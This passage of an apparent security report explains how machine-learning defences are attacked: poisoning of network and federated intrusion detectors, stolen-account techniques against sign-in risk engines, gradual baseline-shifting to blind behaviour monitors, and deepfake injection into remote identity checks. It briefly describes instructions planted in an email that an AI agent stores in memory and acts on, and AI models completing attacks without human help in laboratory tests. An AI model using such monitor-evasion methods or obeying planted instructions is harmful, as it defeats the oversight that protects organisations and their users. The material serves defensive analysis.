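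An attacker can also plant a backdoor without false labels. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) adapts the clean-label method that Severi had earlier used on Windows malware. The targeted detector groups a machine's connections into 30-second windows and computes counts, sums and extremes for each. The attacker can add connections but not remove them, which limits the trigger to values that extra traffic can produce. The attacker uses a small sample of labelled traffic to pick eight informative features and find a run of malicious connections with high values for them. Software under the attacker's control then replays those connections during otherwise harmless activity, so the windows keep their harmless label.

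On recordings of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), this attack succeeded up to 70% of the time against boosted trees with 0.1% of the windows poisoned, and 95% of the time with 1%. The attacker did not need to query the victim's model, because feature rankings from the attacker's own sample worked at least as well on average. A standard anomaly detector found almost none of the poison without also raising an overwhelming number of false alarms. But the attack's success depended heavily on the features. Against a neural network that learned its own summary of each block of 100 connections, it succeeded only 7% of the time at 1% poisoning and 63% at 10%.

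Severi and colleagues took more care than most to keep the traffic realistic, replaying real connections in their original order. They note that some connections depend on others that may fall outside the window, and that a variant with artificially generated connections could produce sequences the network protocol does not allow. The attacker also needs to run the software where the defender will record its traffic as harmless, which probably means having an unnoticed foothold inside the network.

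### Detectors that train together

In federated learning, several organisations or households train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy on its own traffic and sends the result to a server. The server averages the copies, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$G=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,W_i$$

Here Wᵢ is client i's model, nᵢ is the number of its training samples and n is the total. The server never receives the traffic, which protects privacy but leaves the server unable to check the flows or their labels.

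*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger et al., 2020) showed that an attacker can poison a federated intrusion detector without controlling a client. In the system studied, each home has a security gateway that learns the normal traffic of devices such as cameras and smart plugs. The gateway trains on traffic that raises no alarm, so the attacker doesn't have to falsify labels. A hijacked device mixes small amounts of malicious traffic into its usual activity, and the gateway learns to treat it as normal. Stolen accounts can shift a user's baseline in a similar way.

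On average, malicious traffic could reach about 37% of the volume of normal traffic before the detector detected it. When 20 of 100 gateways had hijacked devices behind them and malicious traffic was at a 35% share, the shared model accepted all the malicious traffic. Nguyen and colleagues then tested two defences with 25 of the 100 gateways affected. The first sorted the submitted models into two groups and discarded the smaller. It caught the attack at a 30% share, but at 20% the attack still succeeded completely after three rounds. The second limited the size of each update and added random noise. At the strongest noise setting, the attack still succeeded, and the proportion of normal traffic that the model recognised fell to 94.2%. Affecting a fifth of all gateways would be difficult for an attacker, but each model covers only one type of device, so a flaw in a single popular camera could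 be enough.

Later defences give the server a small trusted dataset and favour clients whose models behave like one trained on it. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested this idea with ten clients, up to two of them malicious and able to change their own labels. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the result depended on how far the trigger moved the features. With a small trigger, of size 0.5 on a standardised scale, the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time without a defence, 23% with FLTrust, an established defence, and 10% with RepGuard, which Tusar and Sazid proposed. At size 2 and above, it succeeded almost every time, whatever the defence.

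Tusar and Sazid also say that earlier studies looked more encouraging because many defences tested the clients' models with the attacker's exact trigger, which a real defender would not have. Giving RepGuard the exact trigger cut the backdoor's success rate from 49% to 12% at a moderate trigger size. The results varied greatly between runs and between datasets. On a version of UNSW-NB15, the defences reduced even a strong backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to between 40% and 59%. All these triggers were numbers added to a table, so it is unclear whether an attacker could produce the large ones in working traffic.

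## Stolen accounts against sign-in risk scoring and behaviour monitoring

An attacker who wants malicious traffic recorded as harmless usually needs a foothold inside the network, and a stolen account is a common way to get one. Sign-in risk engines and behaviour monitoring tools are meant to detect stolen accounts. The first scores the risk of each login, and the second monitors what the account does afterwards.

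### How a risk engine scores a login

Microsoft Entra ID checks logins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud software. According to Microsoft's *What are risk detections?*, the service's ID Protection component assesses "sign-in risk", the probability that the account's owner did not authorise a particular login, and "user risk", which concerns the account as a whole. ID Protection also learns from Microsoft's consumer and Xbox accounts, so it can recognise an attacker's address that has not appeared in an organisation's own logins before.

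*Entra ID Protection*, a detection rule from the security monitoring software company Elastic, lists some of the signals used to score sign-in risk. They include IP addresses that hide the user's location, signs of mass password guessing, unusual use of login tokens, and "impossible travel", such as a login from London followed an hour later by one from Singapore.

Microsoft does not publish how it calculates the risk, as Elastic's *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in* points out. One standard way to combine such signals is Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that any login is an intruder's and multiplies them by a ratio for each signal s:

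$$\frac{P(\text{intruder}\mid s)}{P(\text{owner}\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{intruder})}{P(\text{owner})}\times\prod_j\frac{P(s_j\mid\text{intruder})}{P(s_j\mid\text{owner})}$$

The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Signal | Share of intruders' logins | Share of owners' logins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New country | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| New device | 90% | 3% | 30 |
| Address that hides the location | 30% | 0.5% | 60 |

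Suppose one in 10,000 logins with the correct password is an intruder's. A login with all three signals then has an 88% chance of being malicious. If the intruder connects through somebody's home internet line in the owner's country, only the new device remains, and the chance falls to 0.13%. To stop that intruder, the engine would have to challenge every new device, which means 3% of the owners' logins. (The multiplication treats the signals as independent. In practice a traveller often has a new country and an unusual network at the same time, so a real engine has to correct for the overlap.)

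Entra rates the result as low, medium or high risk. Administrators set rules for these levels, such as blocking the login or requiring multifactor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Some detections happen during the login and others only later, when the intruder may already be inside. *Unified risk signals in Microsoft Entra ID Protection* (2026) describes a newer feature that combines these detections with alerts from Microsoft Defender, a threat-detection product, into a single measure of user risk.

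### What each kind of theft leaves to detect

In password spraying, the attacker tries one or two common passwords on thousands of accounts, so that no account collects enough failures to lock. Two failures on one account look like a typo, so the attack is obvious only to a provider that compares accounts and sees the same two guesses on 10,000 of them. Spreading the guesses over many home internet connections hides the common address but not the surge in failures. Even if a guess succeeds, the attacker is signing in from a new device and lacks the second factor that multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* notes that MFA blocks most attempts but often doesn't cover service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people.

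Phishing that relays the login gets past ordinary MFA. The victim types a password and a one-time code into a fake page, which forwards both to the real service and keeps the resulting session. The login then has no wrong password or missing code for the risk engine to detect, but the engine still receives the relaying server's address and browser details unless the attacker imitates the victim's. According to a study guide, Open Exam Prep's *4.6 Microsoft Entra ID Protection and Risk* (2026), users can lower their own risk level by passing MFA or resetting their password. In principle, an intruder who relays the victim's code could therefore clear the warning that the intrusion caused.

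An attacker with a stolen session token can use an account without entering a password or code. The token is a string of data that the service gives the browser after a successful login to prove that the user has already signed in. Malware on the victim's computer can copy it. Because the thief never logs in, an engine that scores only logins will miss the intrusion. The remaining sign is the token's use from a new address or browser. Resetting the password may not help, and defenders often have to revoke the token itself.

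Device-code phishing abuses a login method for devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions and meeting-room screens. The device displays a short code, which the user enters on a computer or phone to approve the login. The attacker starts such a login and tricks the victim into approving it on Microsoft's genuine page. The password, MFA check and website are all real, so they don't reveal the attack.

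A criminal service called EvilTokens sold this attack for $1,500 plus $500 a month. The service compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations between February 2026 and September, when Microsoft and its partners disrupted it, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites.

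Attackers kept using the method after the service ended. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) relays findings by the security company Huntress about a single operation in November that registered 468 fake Windows devices to 326 accounts at 305 organisations. A registered device receives a long-lasting token that survives a password reset, so defenders have to delete the device. The attackers left some evidence for the risk-scoring engine, because they used the tokens from a new address and country and gave most of the fake devices names in the same format. Huntress found that format by comparing records from hundreds of organisations, but with roughly one victim per organisation, hardly any organisation could have found it in its own records.

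In help-desk impersonation, a caller poses as an employee and persuades support staff, who can replace lost passwords and phones, to register a new phone for the account. The risk-scoring engine can still detect a reset followed closely by a login from a new device, but an employee who really has lost a phone produces the same sequence. After a few uneventful logins, the intruder's phone may also become one of the account's familiar devices.

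### What AI has changed so far

Microsoft (2026) writes in an article on its October Digital Defense Report that AI shortens parts of an attack from days to seconds. That claim covers attacks in general, but the best evidence on stolen accounts comes from EvilTokens, which Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) ranks among the leading phishing services. Its AI features helped write the lures and pick out victims in finance, executive or administrative jobs, so customers could find people able to move money without reading thousands of mailboxes. In some intrusions, customers registered a new device within ten minutes, which leaves little time to act on a detection that arrives after the login.

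These figures do not isolate the effect of AI. The login method that EvilTokens abused worked without AI, and nobody has published a comparison with a similar service without AI features. IntelFusions notes that some operators waited hours before taking any action.

A November summary for security chiefs by Microsoft (2026) gives a rough timeline of how AI came to carry out attacks by itself. AI helped run an espionage campaign in autumn 2025, completed whole attacks in laboratories between April and June 2026, and began completing them against real targets in July. In the laboratory, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company without human help. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute that would take a person about 20 hours.

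The simulated company in the 32-step test had no defenders, so the test does not show whether a risk engine or behaviour monitor would have stopped the models. In the real AI-run intrusions that Microsoft observed, the attackers got in through outdated software exposed to the internet rather than through stolen accounts. According to the summary, such activity remains rare and people still direct most complex intrusions.

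Microsoft's overall counts don't show a surge in identity attacks either. Its systems analysed an average of 31 million identity risk detections a day in the year to June 2026, compared with 38 million in the previous report. The fall doesn't prove that attacks declined, because changes to the detectors can also move the count. But these totals give little support to the claim that AI has already multiplied account theft.

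### Learning what is normal for an account

Once an intruder is in, the behaviour monitor compares the account's activity with its baseline. An employee's baseline may cover their working hours, the applications they open and the amount of data they send. A device's baseline may cover the programs that normally run on it. A service account that copies the same three databases every night has a much narrower baseline than a salesperson, so a small deviation is more informative.

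A simple monitor keeps one number B for each measurement and moves it part of the way towards each day's value u:

$$B_{\text{new}}=B+\alpha\,(u-B)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when a day's traffic, u, exceeds k times the baseline, B. Suppose k is 1.5, the weight α given to each new day is 0.1, and an account normally sends 100 megabytes a day, so the alarm limit starts at 150 megabytes. If an intruder raises the account's traffic to exactly the limit every day, the baseline grows by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, a day.

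| Days at the limit | Baseline (MB) | Alarm limit (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 10 | 163 | 244 |
| 20 | 265 | 398 |
| 30 | 432 | 648 |
| 39 | 670 | 1,006 |

After 39 days, the account can send 1,000 megabytes in a day without triggering an alarm. The rising limit also helps an intruder who never needs to send that much in one day. Stealing 10 gigabytes would take 200 days at the original limit of 50 megabytes a day, but takes 35 days as the limit rises.

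A slower baseline is safer but causes more false alarms. With α at 0.01, the intruder needs 381 days to reach 1,000 megabytes. But if an honest employee changes jobs and starts sending 200 megabytes a day, the fast baseline raises alarms for four days before it catches up, and the slow one for 41, even if an analyst approves every day's data for learning.

Limiting how often the intruder can act works better. If the owner's traffic stays at 100 megabytes and the intruder can use the account only one day in five, the four normal days pull the baseline back each time, so it never rises much above 116 megabytes. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives this kind of limit for a detector that measures distance from a moving average, with attackers who control all or only some of the data. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of harmless-looking samples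 an attacker would need to get a real attack past each of three other common detectors. A defender could use such estimates to decide which baselines need a second check. In the upload example, an extra alarm for any baseline that doubles within a month would go off after 15 days.

An attacker can also make a planned action look less unusual by adding other rare events to the data a monitor learns from. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* examines a monitor that learns which programs normally start which others, using a model that many computers build together, and ranks unusual combinations by rarity. An attacker who controls one computer can report many rare but unrelated combinations, which lowers the thresholds for what counts as rare.

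### ANTIDOTE and the slowly boiled frog

The best-known measurements of baseline poisoning come from network traffic, not user accounts. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that an internet provider might use to spot denial-of-service floods crossing its network. Their traffic data came from Abilene, a US research network.

The detector measures the traffic on every link. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns, called principal components, account for most of the variation. On Abilene, four were enough. The detector splits each new set of measurements y into a part that fits these patterns and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large:

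$$y=y_{\text{normal}}+y_{\text{rest}} \qquad \text{alarm if } \lVert y_{\text{rest}}\rVert^2>Q$$

With only two links, the traffic can be plotted on a graph with one axis per link. If traffic on both always changes by the same amount, normal measurements lie along a diagonal line, and a flood on link 1 alone moves the point off it by 71% of the flood's size. If the attacker adds varying amounts of useless traffic, or "chaff", to link 1 during training, the measurements spread out along that link's axis and the line tilts towards it. When the line is 20 degrees from the axis, the distance is only 34% of the flood's size, so a flood twice as large can pass under the same threshold.

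Rubinstein and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The least informed added chaff at random times. A better-informed attacker knew the current traffic on one link and added chaff when the link was already busy, which increases the variation more. They also included an all-knowing attacker, which they considered unrealistic, to show the worst-case damage. With moderate amounts of chaff, the detector did little better than random guessing.

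The detector retrained every week after removing any anomalies it had found. The "Boiling Frog" attack exploited this schedule by starting with a little chaff and adding slightly more each week. It raised the share of missed floods as high as the faster attacks did, using far less chaff but taking longer. The attacker needed control of computers or routers where the traffic entered the network, which is more access than a single stolen account usually provides.

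The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the variance that the original method tries to capture with a measure that extreme values barely affect, the median absolute deviation:

$$\text{MAD}=\text{median}\,\big|x_i-\text{median}(x)\big|$$

For the values 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the standard deviation is about 7 and the MAD is 5. If an attacker changes 110 to 1,000, the standard deviation rises to 361, but the MAD stays at 5. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more extreme values. Rubinstein and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the original detector on clean data and much better under poisoning, protecting nearly all routes through the network.

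Robust statistics help less when a monitor watches only one account. Suppose the upload monitor sets its limit at 1.5 times the average of the last 30 days. An intruder who stays at the limit can send 1,000 megabytes on day 73. Replacing the average with the median delays this only until day 79. The median ignores a few extreme days, but this intruder raises uploads gradually and soon accounts for most of the 30-day window. Comparing the account with those of colleagues in similar jobs would help more, as long as the intruder doesn't control their accounts too.

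### Feedback and lockouts

Analysts can correct a risk engine by hand. Devicie's *How to investigate risky users and risky sign ins and risk detection* describes how to confirm a login as safe or compromised in Entra, and how to dismiss a user's risk. If an engine learns from these decisions, they act as training labels, like the "not spam" votes that spammers tried to exploit.

An intruder can get a login marked as safe without taking over an analyst's account. If the analyst emails an employee about a login from Lisbon, an intruder who controls the employee's mailbox could reply that the trip came up at short notice, then delete the exchange. The analyst would then mark the login as safe in good faith. EvilTokens customers already set up inbox rules to hide their correspondence, so they could easily hide this exchange from the mailbox's owner. Calling the employee on a number already on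 file avoids the problem, though it takes longer. Microsoft keeps its risk score calculation secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much one false confirmation would change later scores.

Attackers can also use the defences to lock out an account's owner. Anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the account locks. If ten failures lock an account for half an hour, 480 attempts a day keep it locked. Doing this to all 1,000 employees of a company takes fewer than six attempts a second. A common remedy is to count failures from familiar and unfamiliar places separately, so that strangers' failures don't lock the owner out on their usual laptop. Rules that block high-risk users need similar care if strangers' failed attempts can raise a user's risk.

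### Accounts for AI agents

Behaviour monitoring is harder with AI agents, programs that use a language model to do jobs such as answering mail or preparing reports. An agent may work at any hour, from a data centre, and read ten files one day and 4,000 the next because it was given a bigger job. Most behaviour that would be unusual for an employee's account is normal for an agent. An agent's baseline is also less stable than that of an ordinary service account, which repeats the same task.

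Sharing an account makes this worse. If an employee opens 40 files a day and an agent opens 4,000 under the same name, and the alarm is set at 1.5 times their combined baseline, an intruder could open another 2,020 files a day unnoticed. That is about 50 times as many as the employee opens. Microsoft's November summary, which reports that 88% of enterprises are experimenting with agents, recommends that each agent have its own identity and a named human sponsor.

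Giving an AI agent a separate identity makes misuse easier to trace but doesn't prevent it. In Microsoft's records of attacks on AI systems running in its Azure cloud, abuse of identities and credentials made up 10% of the activity, while malicious links made up 52%. An attacker can place instructions in an email that an agent reads and stores in its memory. The agent then acts on them under its own account from its usual location, so the risk engine has no suspicious login to score.

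### Would a better login solve the problem?

Many security specialists would reply that organisations should replace passwords with passkeys instead of trying to guess who is typing a password. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key stored on the user's device and tied to one website. The site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the site's address. An attacker has no password to guess, and because a fake page has the wrong address, the real service rejects any signature that the page obtains.

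Microsoft's 2026 report lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards. A year earlier, Microsoft wrote that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. MFA is therefore largely effective when measured by number of attempts, but nearly all the attempts in that year's figures were password attacks, which even a simple second factor stops. The 99% figure barely reflects the relayed, stolen and device-code logins that defeat ordinary MFA.

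Passkeys stop relayed logins too, but not every other method. In device-code phishing, the victim can use a passkey on the genuine page and still approve the attacker's session. Microsoft advises blocking device-code login wherever possible and allowing it only for specific meeting-room equipment. A token stolen after login works regardless of how the user signed in, unless the service ties it to the user's device. Help-desk staff can still register an impostor's passkey if they believe the caller. Service accounts and software agents have nobody present to confirm a login.

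An organisation should probably strengthen its sign-in methods before buying more advanced behaviour monitoring, since using passkeys and blocking device-code sign-in remove whole classes of attack without adding false alarms. The remaining intrusions will mostly start with a valid session or a legitimate reset. A risk engine has the least evidence in those cases, so detection depends more on behavioural baselines that an intruder can shift.

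## Deepfakes against remote identity checks

Banks and lenders now open accounts for people they never meet, and use remote identity checks to confirm that the applicant is the person on the identity card. Criminals attack these checks with AI-made faces and documents to open new accounts in other people's names instead of stealing existing ones.

### From identity card to decision

The applicant photographs an identity card and then takes a selfie or a short video. Software checks the card, compares the two faces and tests whether a living person was in front of the camera. A risk engine combines the results with data about the phone, the network and the application. Machine-learning models can do all of these jobs, although some services use fixed rules for the risk engine.

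| Step | What the model does | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Document capture | Reads the card and looks for signs of forgery | A physical card is in front of the camera |
| Selfie | Finds the face and crops the picture | The picture comes from the phone's own camera |
| Face match | Scores how alike the selfie and the card's portrait are | Nobody has altered either picture |
| Liveness test | Separates living faces from photos, screens and masks | The camera recorded what the model receives |
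| Risk decision | Scores the phone, the network and the application | The phone reports its own properties truthfully |

For the face match, a neural network turns each face into a row of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar rows. The matcher measures how closely the rows a and b point in the same direction, and accepts the pair above a fixed threshold:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

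NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which US federal agencies follow, set error limits for identity checks. A face matcher must wrongly match at most one pair in 10,000 and wrongly reject at most one genuine pair in 100. An automated document check must accept at most 10% of forged documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones. Fewer than 7% of impostors who present a fake face to the camera must be able to get through.

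If a service only just meets these limits, and its document check and liveness test fail independently, 0.7% of attempts with a forged card and a mask would get past both. A forger who could make 100 separate attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, so the service also has to limit retries. At the same limits, the document check and the face match would together turn away about 11% of honest applicants, who would need another way to prove who they are.

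The face match itself does little to stop a forger, who can replace the portrait on the card or put the cardholder's face in the video so that the two match.

### In front of the camera or behind it

In a presentation attack, the impostor shows a real camera a false face, such as a printed photo, an image on a screen or a mask. In a digital injection attack, the impostor feeds false images into the check in place of the camera's output. CEN/TS 18099, the European specification for testing defences against injection, places the attack between the camera and the software that extracts features from the image. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which reproduces part of the specification, the older ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover only attacks in front of the camera.

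A liveness model is trained on recordings of real and fake faces, and learns to recognise the traces of a fake object in front of a lens. Paper is flat, a screen has a pixel grid and reflects light, and a mask has edges and doesn't move like skin.

An injected video involves no such object. Suppose a criminal obtains a video that the victim once recorded with an ordinary phone and injects it into a check. Every frame shows a living person filmed by a real camera, so "live" is the correct label for the task the model was trained on. A more accurate model would give the same label with more confidence. But the frames didn't come from the camera of the phone used for the check during that session, and the pixels may contain no evidence of that.

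An injected deepfake is slightly easier to catch, because the software that generated it may leave traces in the video. A model trained only on photos, screens and masks is unlikely to have learned to detect those traces, but a vendor can add deepfakes to the training data. NIST says liveness tests give some protection against injection, since the forged video still has to pass them, but warns that they can't handle every case.

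Good liveness tests may have encouraged injection. Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, told a 2024 meeting covered by Biometric Update that the best systems easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites specialists who say that presentation attacks are mostly manual, whereas an attacker who can inject one video can inject thousands.

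### Swapped, animated and invented faces

A face swap replaces the face in a video with somebody else's and keeps the original expressions and head movements. An animated photo is a single still picture that software makes blink, smile or turn. Both suit a criminal who has a victim's genuine identity document and needs a matching face. A synthetic face belongs to nobody, so it needs a forged or AI-generated document. The face match then succeeds because both pictures show the same invented person. Only a check against outside records, such as those of the authority that supposedly issued the document, is likely to reveal that the person doesn't exist.

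Good real-time face swaps were still uncommon in early 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools that researchers had collected from criminal forums and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could feed the result straight into a video check. Six of the 17 preserved subtle expressions. These counts are based on the makers' advertising rather than on tests, so they may overstate what the tools could do, but the technology has also had more than a year and a half to improve since then.

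The review also covered eight tools that replace a camera's output. Three were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Most seemed unlikely to defeat modern checks reliably, because they had problems with delays and video formats and left traces on the device.

### An Indonesian lender in 2024

In late August 2024, an Indonesian financial institution reported deepfake fraud in its mobile app and asked the security company Group-IB to investigate. The app already checked for modified phones and for emulators (programs that imitate a phone on another machine). New customers then had to pass face recognition and a liveness test.

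The fraudsters had collected victims' identity documents through malware, social media and criminal markets. They used AI to change details such as hair and clothing in the document portrait, then submitted the altered picture to the face check when applying for loans. The changes presumably made the picture look like a new selfie rather than a copy of the card. Some of the devices also had software that replaces the camera's output with a prepared video.

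Group-IB found more than 1,100 fraudulent accounts operated from 45 devices (41 Android and four iOS), or about 24 accounts per device. Many of the Android devices had identical attributes, which suggests that they were copies of the app running side by side on one phone, so there were probably fewer than 45 physical phones. This pattern linked accounts whose pictures showed different people.

The 1,100 accounts are useful evidence, but Group-IB does not report how many loans the institution paid out, how much it lost or whether anyone was arrested. Its estimate that such fraud could cost Indonesia $138.5 million over three months is little more than a guess. Group-IB applied the fraud rate among the institution's 2 million users, about 0.05%, to 166.2 million working-age Indonesians, which gives 83,100 cases. At $5,000 per loan, those cases would cost $415.5 million. The published figure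 is exactly a third of that, so it may be a monthly figure mislabelled as a three-month total. Both figures also assume that every eligible adult is as exposed as this institution's users and that every attempt produces a full-sized loan.

### What vendors count

Most public numbers on these attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. The identity company iProov recorded a 741% rise in injection attacks over a year, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS*. Attacks on Apple's iOS devices, which had been comparatively safe, were up 1,151% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Entrust, another identity company, has reported a 40% rise.

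A rise of 1,151% could mean that 2 attacks became 25, or that 200,000 became 2.5 million. Without the starting number, a reader can't tell which. A vendor's count also depends on more than the criminals' activity:

$$\text{attacks recorded}=\text{checks screened}\times\text{share that are attacks}\times\text{share of attacks detected}$$

If a vendor doubles its business in a year and its new detector catches 80% of attacks instead of 40%, it will record four times as many attacks, a rise of 300%, even if attacks are as common as before. Differences in customers and detectors could explain much of the gap between iProov's figure and Entrust's. Vendors also benefit when customers are worried, so they have a reason to publish their most alarming comparison.

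Actual counts are more useful, but they need to be compared with the total number of applications. Group-IB recorded 8,065 injection attempts against one financial institution's loan application checks between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day (reported in Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*). That would be roughly 3% of applications if the institution received 1,000 a day, but only 0.03% if it received 100,000.

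According to the bank Citi, deepfakes accounted for nearly 4.7% of fraud attempts in 2024, up from 0.10% in 2022, and for nearly 12% in consumer credit. This suggests that most identity fraud still used other methods, but it doesn't show how many applications were fraudulent. Together, the figures make it very likely that attacks on remote checks are increasing, but they don't support any particular estimate of how common the attacks are.

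### How the products perform in independent tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products at a facility in Maryland and publishes the results without the vendors' names. In its 2025 round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, DHS tested the face match, document check and liveness test separately. It published the results in early 2026.

| Step tested | Systems | Systems that kept wrong acceptances within DHS's limit |
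|---|---|---|
| Face match, against impostors who resemble the victim demographically | 16 | 7 |
| Document check | 7 | 2 |
| Liveness from a selfie alone (passive) | 12 | 1 |
| Liveness with prompted actions (active) | 6 | 3 |

Face matching worked best overall. Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum requirements, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But the median system's false match rate rose 11-fold when the impostor and victim had similar demographics. A matcher that wrongly accepts one random stranger in 10,000 would then accept about one such impostor in 900. The higher rate is more relevant because a criminal with many stolen documents can choose a victim with similar demographics.

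The document checks did badly. One product rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, so it was over three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine card. Another product rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. The genuine cards all came from Maryland and California, so results for other documents could differ.

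Liveness results varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best passive system let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real users. Incode, one of the vendors tested, points out that DHS publishes each product's result for the type of attack it handled worst. A product that stopped three kinds of attack completely and missed 13% of a fourth would score 13%. This makes the products look worse than an average would, but an attacker who learns which method works will keep using it.

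None of these tests covered injection, which is the larger worry, so even a perfect liveness score would not show that a system can resist it. On 21 September 2026, DHS opened applications for a new round with tracks for document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data, according to Newsroom America. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the new round will explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated documents.

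Laboratory scores have been a poor guide to how well deepfake detectors work in practice. NIST's *GenAI* project warns that detectors' performance falls by 45 to 50% between academic tests and practical use. Freely available detectors had drops of the same size in AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of fakes that circulated online in 2024. A detector whose AUC starts near 1 and falls that much does little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better. However, the benchmark mostly contains material such as social media clips, and an identity check has some advantages over a detector judging those, because the service can choose the camera settings, ask for another picture and inspect the phone.

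### Making the camera trustworthy

The most direct defense against injection is to verify that the images came from a real camera. A service's app can look for signs of a virtual camera, an emulator or a modified operating system. But the app runs on the attacker's own phone, and an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify what the app finds. The Indonesian institution used such checks, and the fraudsters got past them.

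Device attestation is harder to falsify. A protected chip in the phone signs a statement that the operating system and the app are unmodified, and the service verifies the signature. The signature doesn't cover what the camera sees, so an impostor can still point an approved phone at a screen. This is a presentation attack rather than an injection, so a liveness model can recognise it. The two defences therefore work much better together than either does alone. Many older phones and ordinary webcams can't provide this statement, so a service that requires it will lose honest customers. Specialists at the European Association for Biometrics think that cameras could sign their images, but don't expect this to become compulsory soon.

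Random challenges make old recordings less useful. If the service asks for three movements in a row, each chosen at random from four, a prepared video has a one in 64 chance of showing the right sequence. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 79%, so the service also needs to limit retries. A live face swap follows the prompts as the impostor moves, and only a delay or a visible flaw may give it away. The World Economic Forum's review found such delays to be a consistent weakness in the tools it covered, but faster hardware and better models will probably reduce them.

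Prompts are also harder for older users. In an earlier DHS round with 660 volunteers, active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median passive system made no such errors.

Media forensics searches the images for signs of forgery, such as flickering edges, mismatched shadows or blinks at odd moments. Compression and poor lighting can hide these signs or produce similar ones in genuine videos. Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose the Indonesian institution had screened all 2 million users with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine users. It would have flagged 990 fraudulent accounts and about 20,000 honest ones, so about one alarm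 in 21 would have been real.

The human reviewer who then checks the alarms can notice things outside a model's training, but is looking at the same injected video. NIST requires services that use live agents to add random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. Access to device records also helps reviewers. In the Indonesian case, 24 accounts on one device would have looked suspicious however good the faces were. Group-IB also recommends that new customers visit a branch for large loans, which prevents injection but gives up the convenience that led lenders to remote checks.

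### Rules and standards at the end of 2026

NIST's guidelines in SP 800-63-4, final since July 2025, require services to use technical controls that increase confidence in the camera and to analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. Services must test their analysis software on both genuine and forged media and, if asked, disclose the rate of missed fakes to organisations that rely on the service. The guidelines recommend device attestation but do not require it. They set a limit of 7% for presentation attacks but none for injection, so a service could comply with a poor detector as long as it documented the result. In March 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria for assessing compliance with the identity-proofing rules, Biometric Update reported.

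CEN/TS 18099 specifies how a laboratory should test defences against injection. The European standards body CEN approved it in October 2024 for an initial three years, and CEN's members were due to comment after two years on whether it should become a full European standard. Testers give each attack points for the time, expertise, equipment and access it requires. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by the testing company iBeta, a test at the "substantial" level includes virtual cameras and emulators, while a test at the "high" level adds attacks that modify the phone's operating system. A pass therefore means little unless the vendor states the level. The scoring should adapt as AI develops, because an attack loses points when new tools make it easier.

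In October, the identity company Idemia Public Security blocked every attack in an injection test by the laboratory BixeLab, according to Burt (2026) in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. This shows that a product can withstand a defined set of attacks. It is weaker evidence about the market as a whole, since a vendor that failed would have little reason to announce the result.

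ISO/IEC 25456, the planned international standard, builds on the European specification. The first working draft, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), went out for comment in April 2025. The standard was still a working draft in mid-2026, when ISO listed its comment period as closed. iBeta expects publication in 2027. A separate ISO project on testing deepfake detection, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is at an earlier stage.

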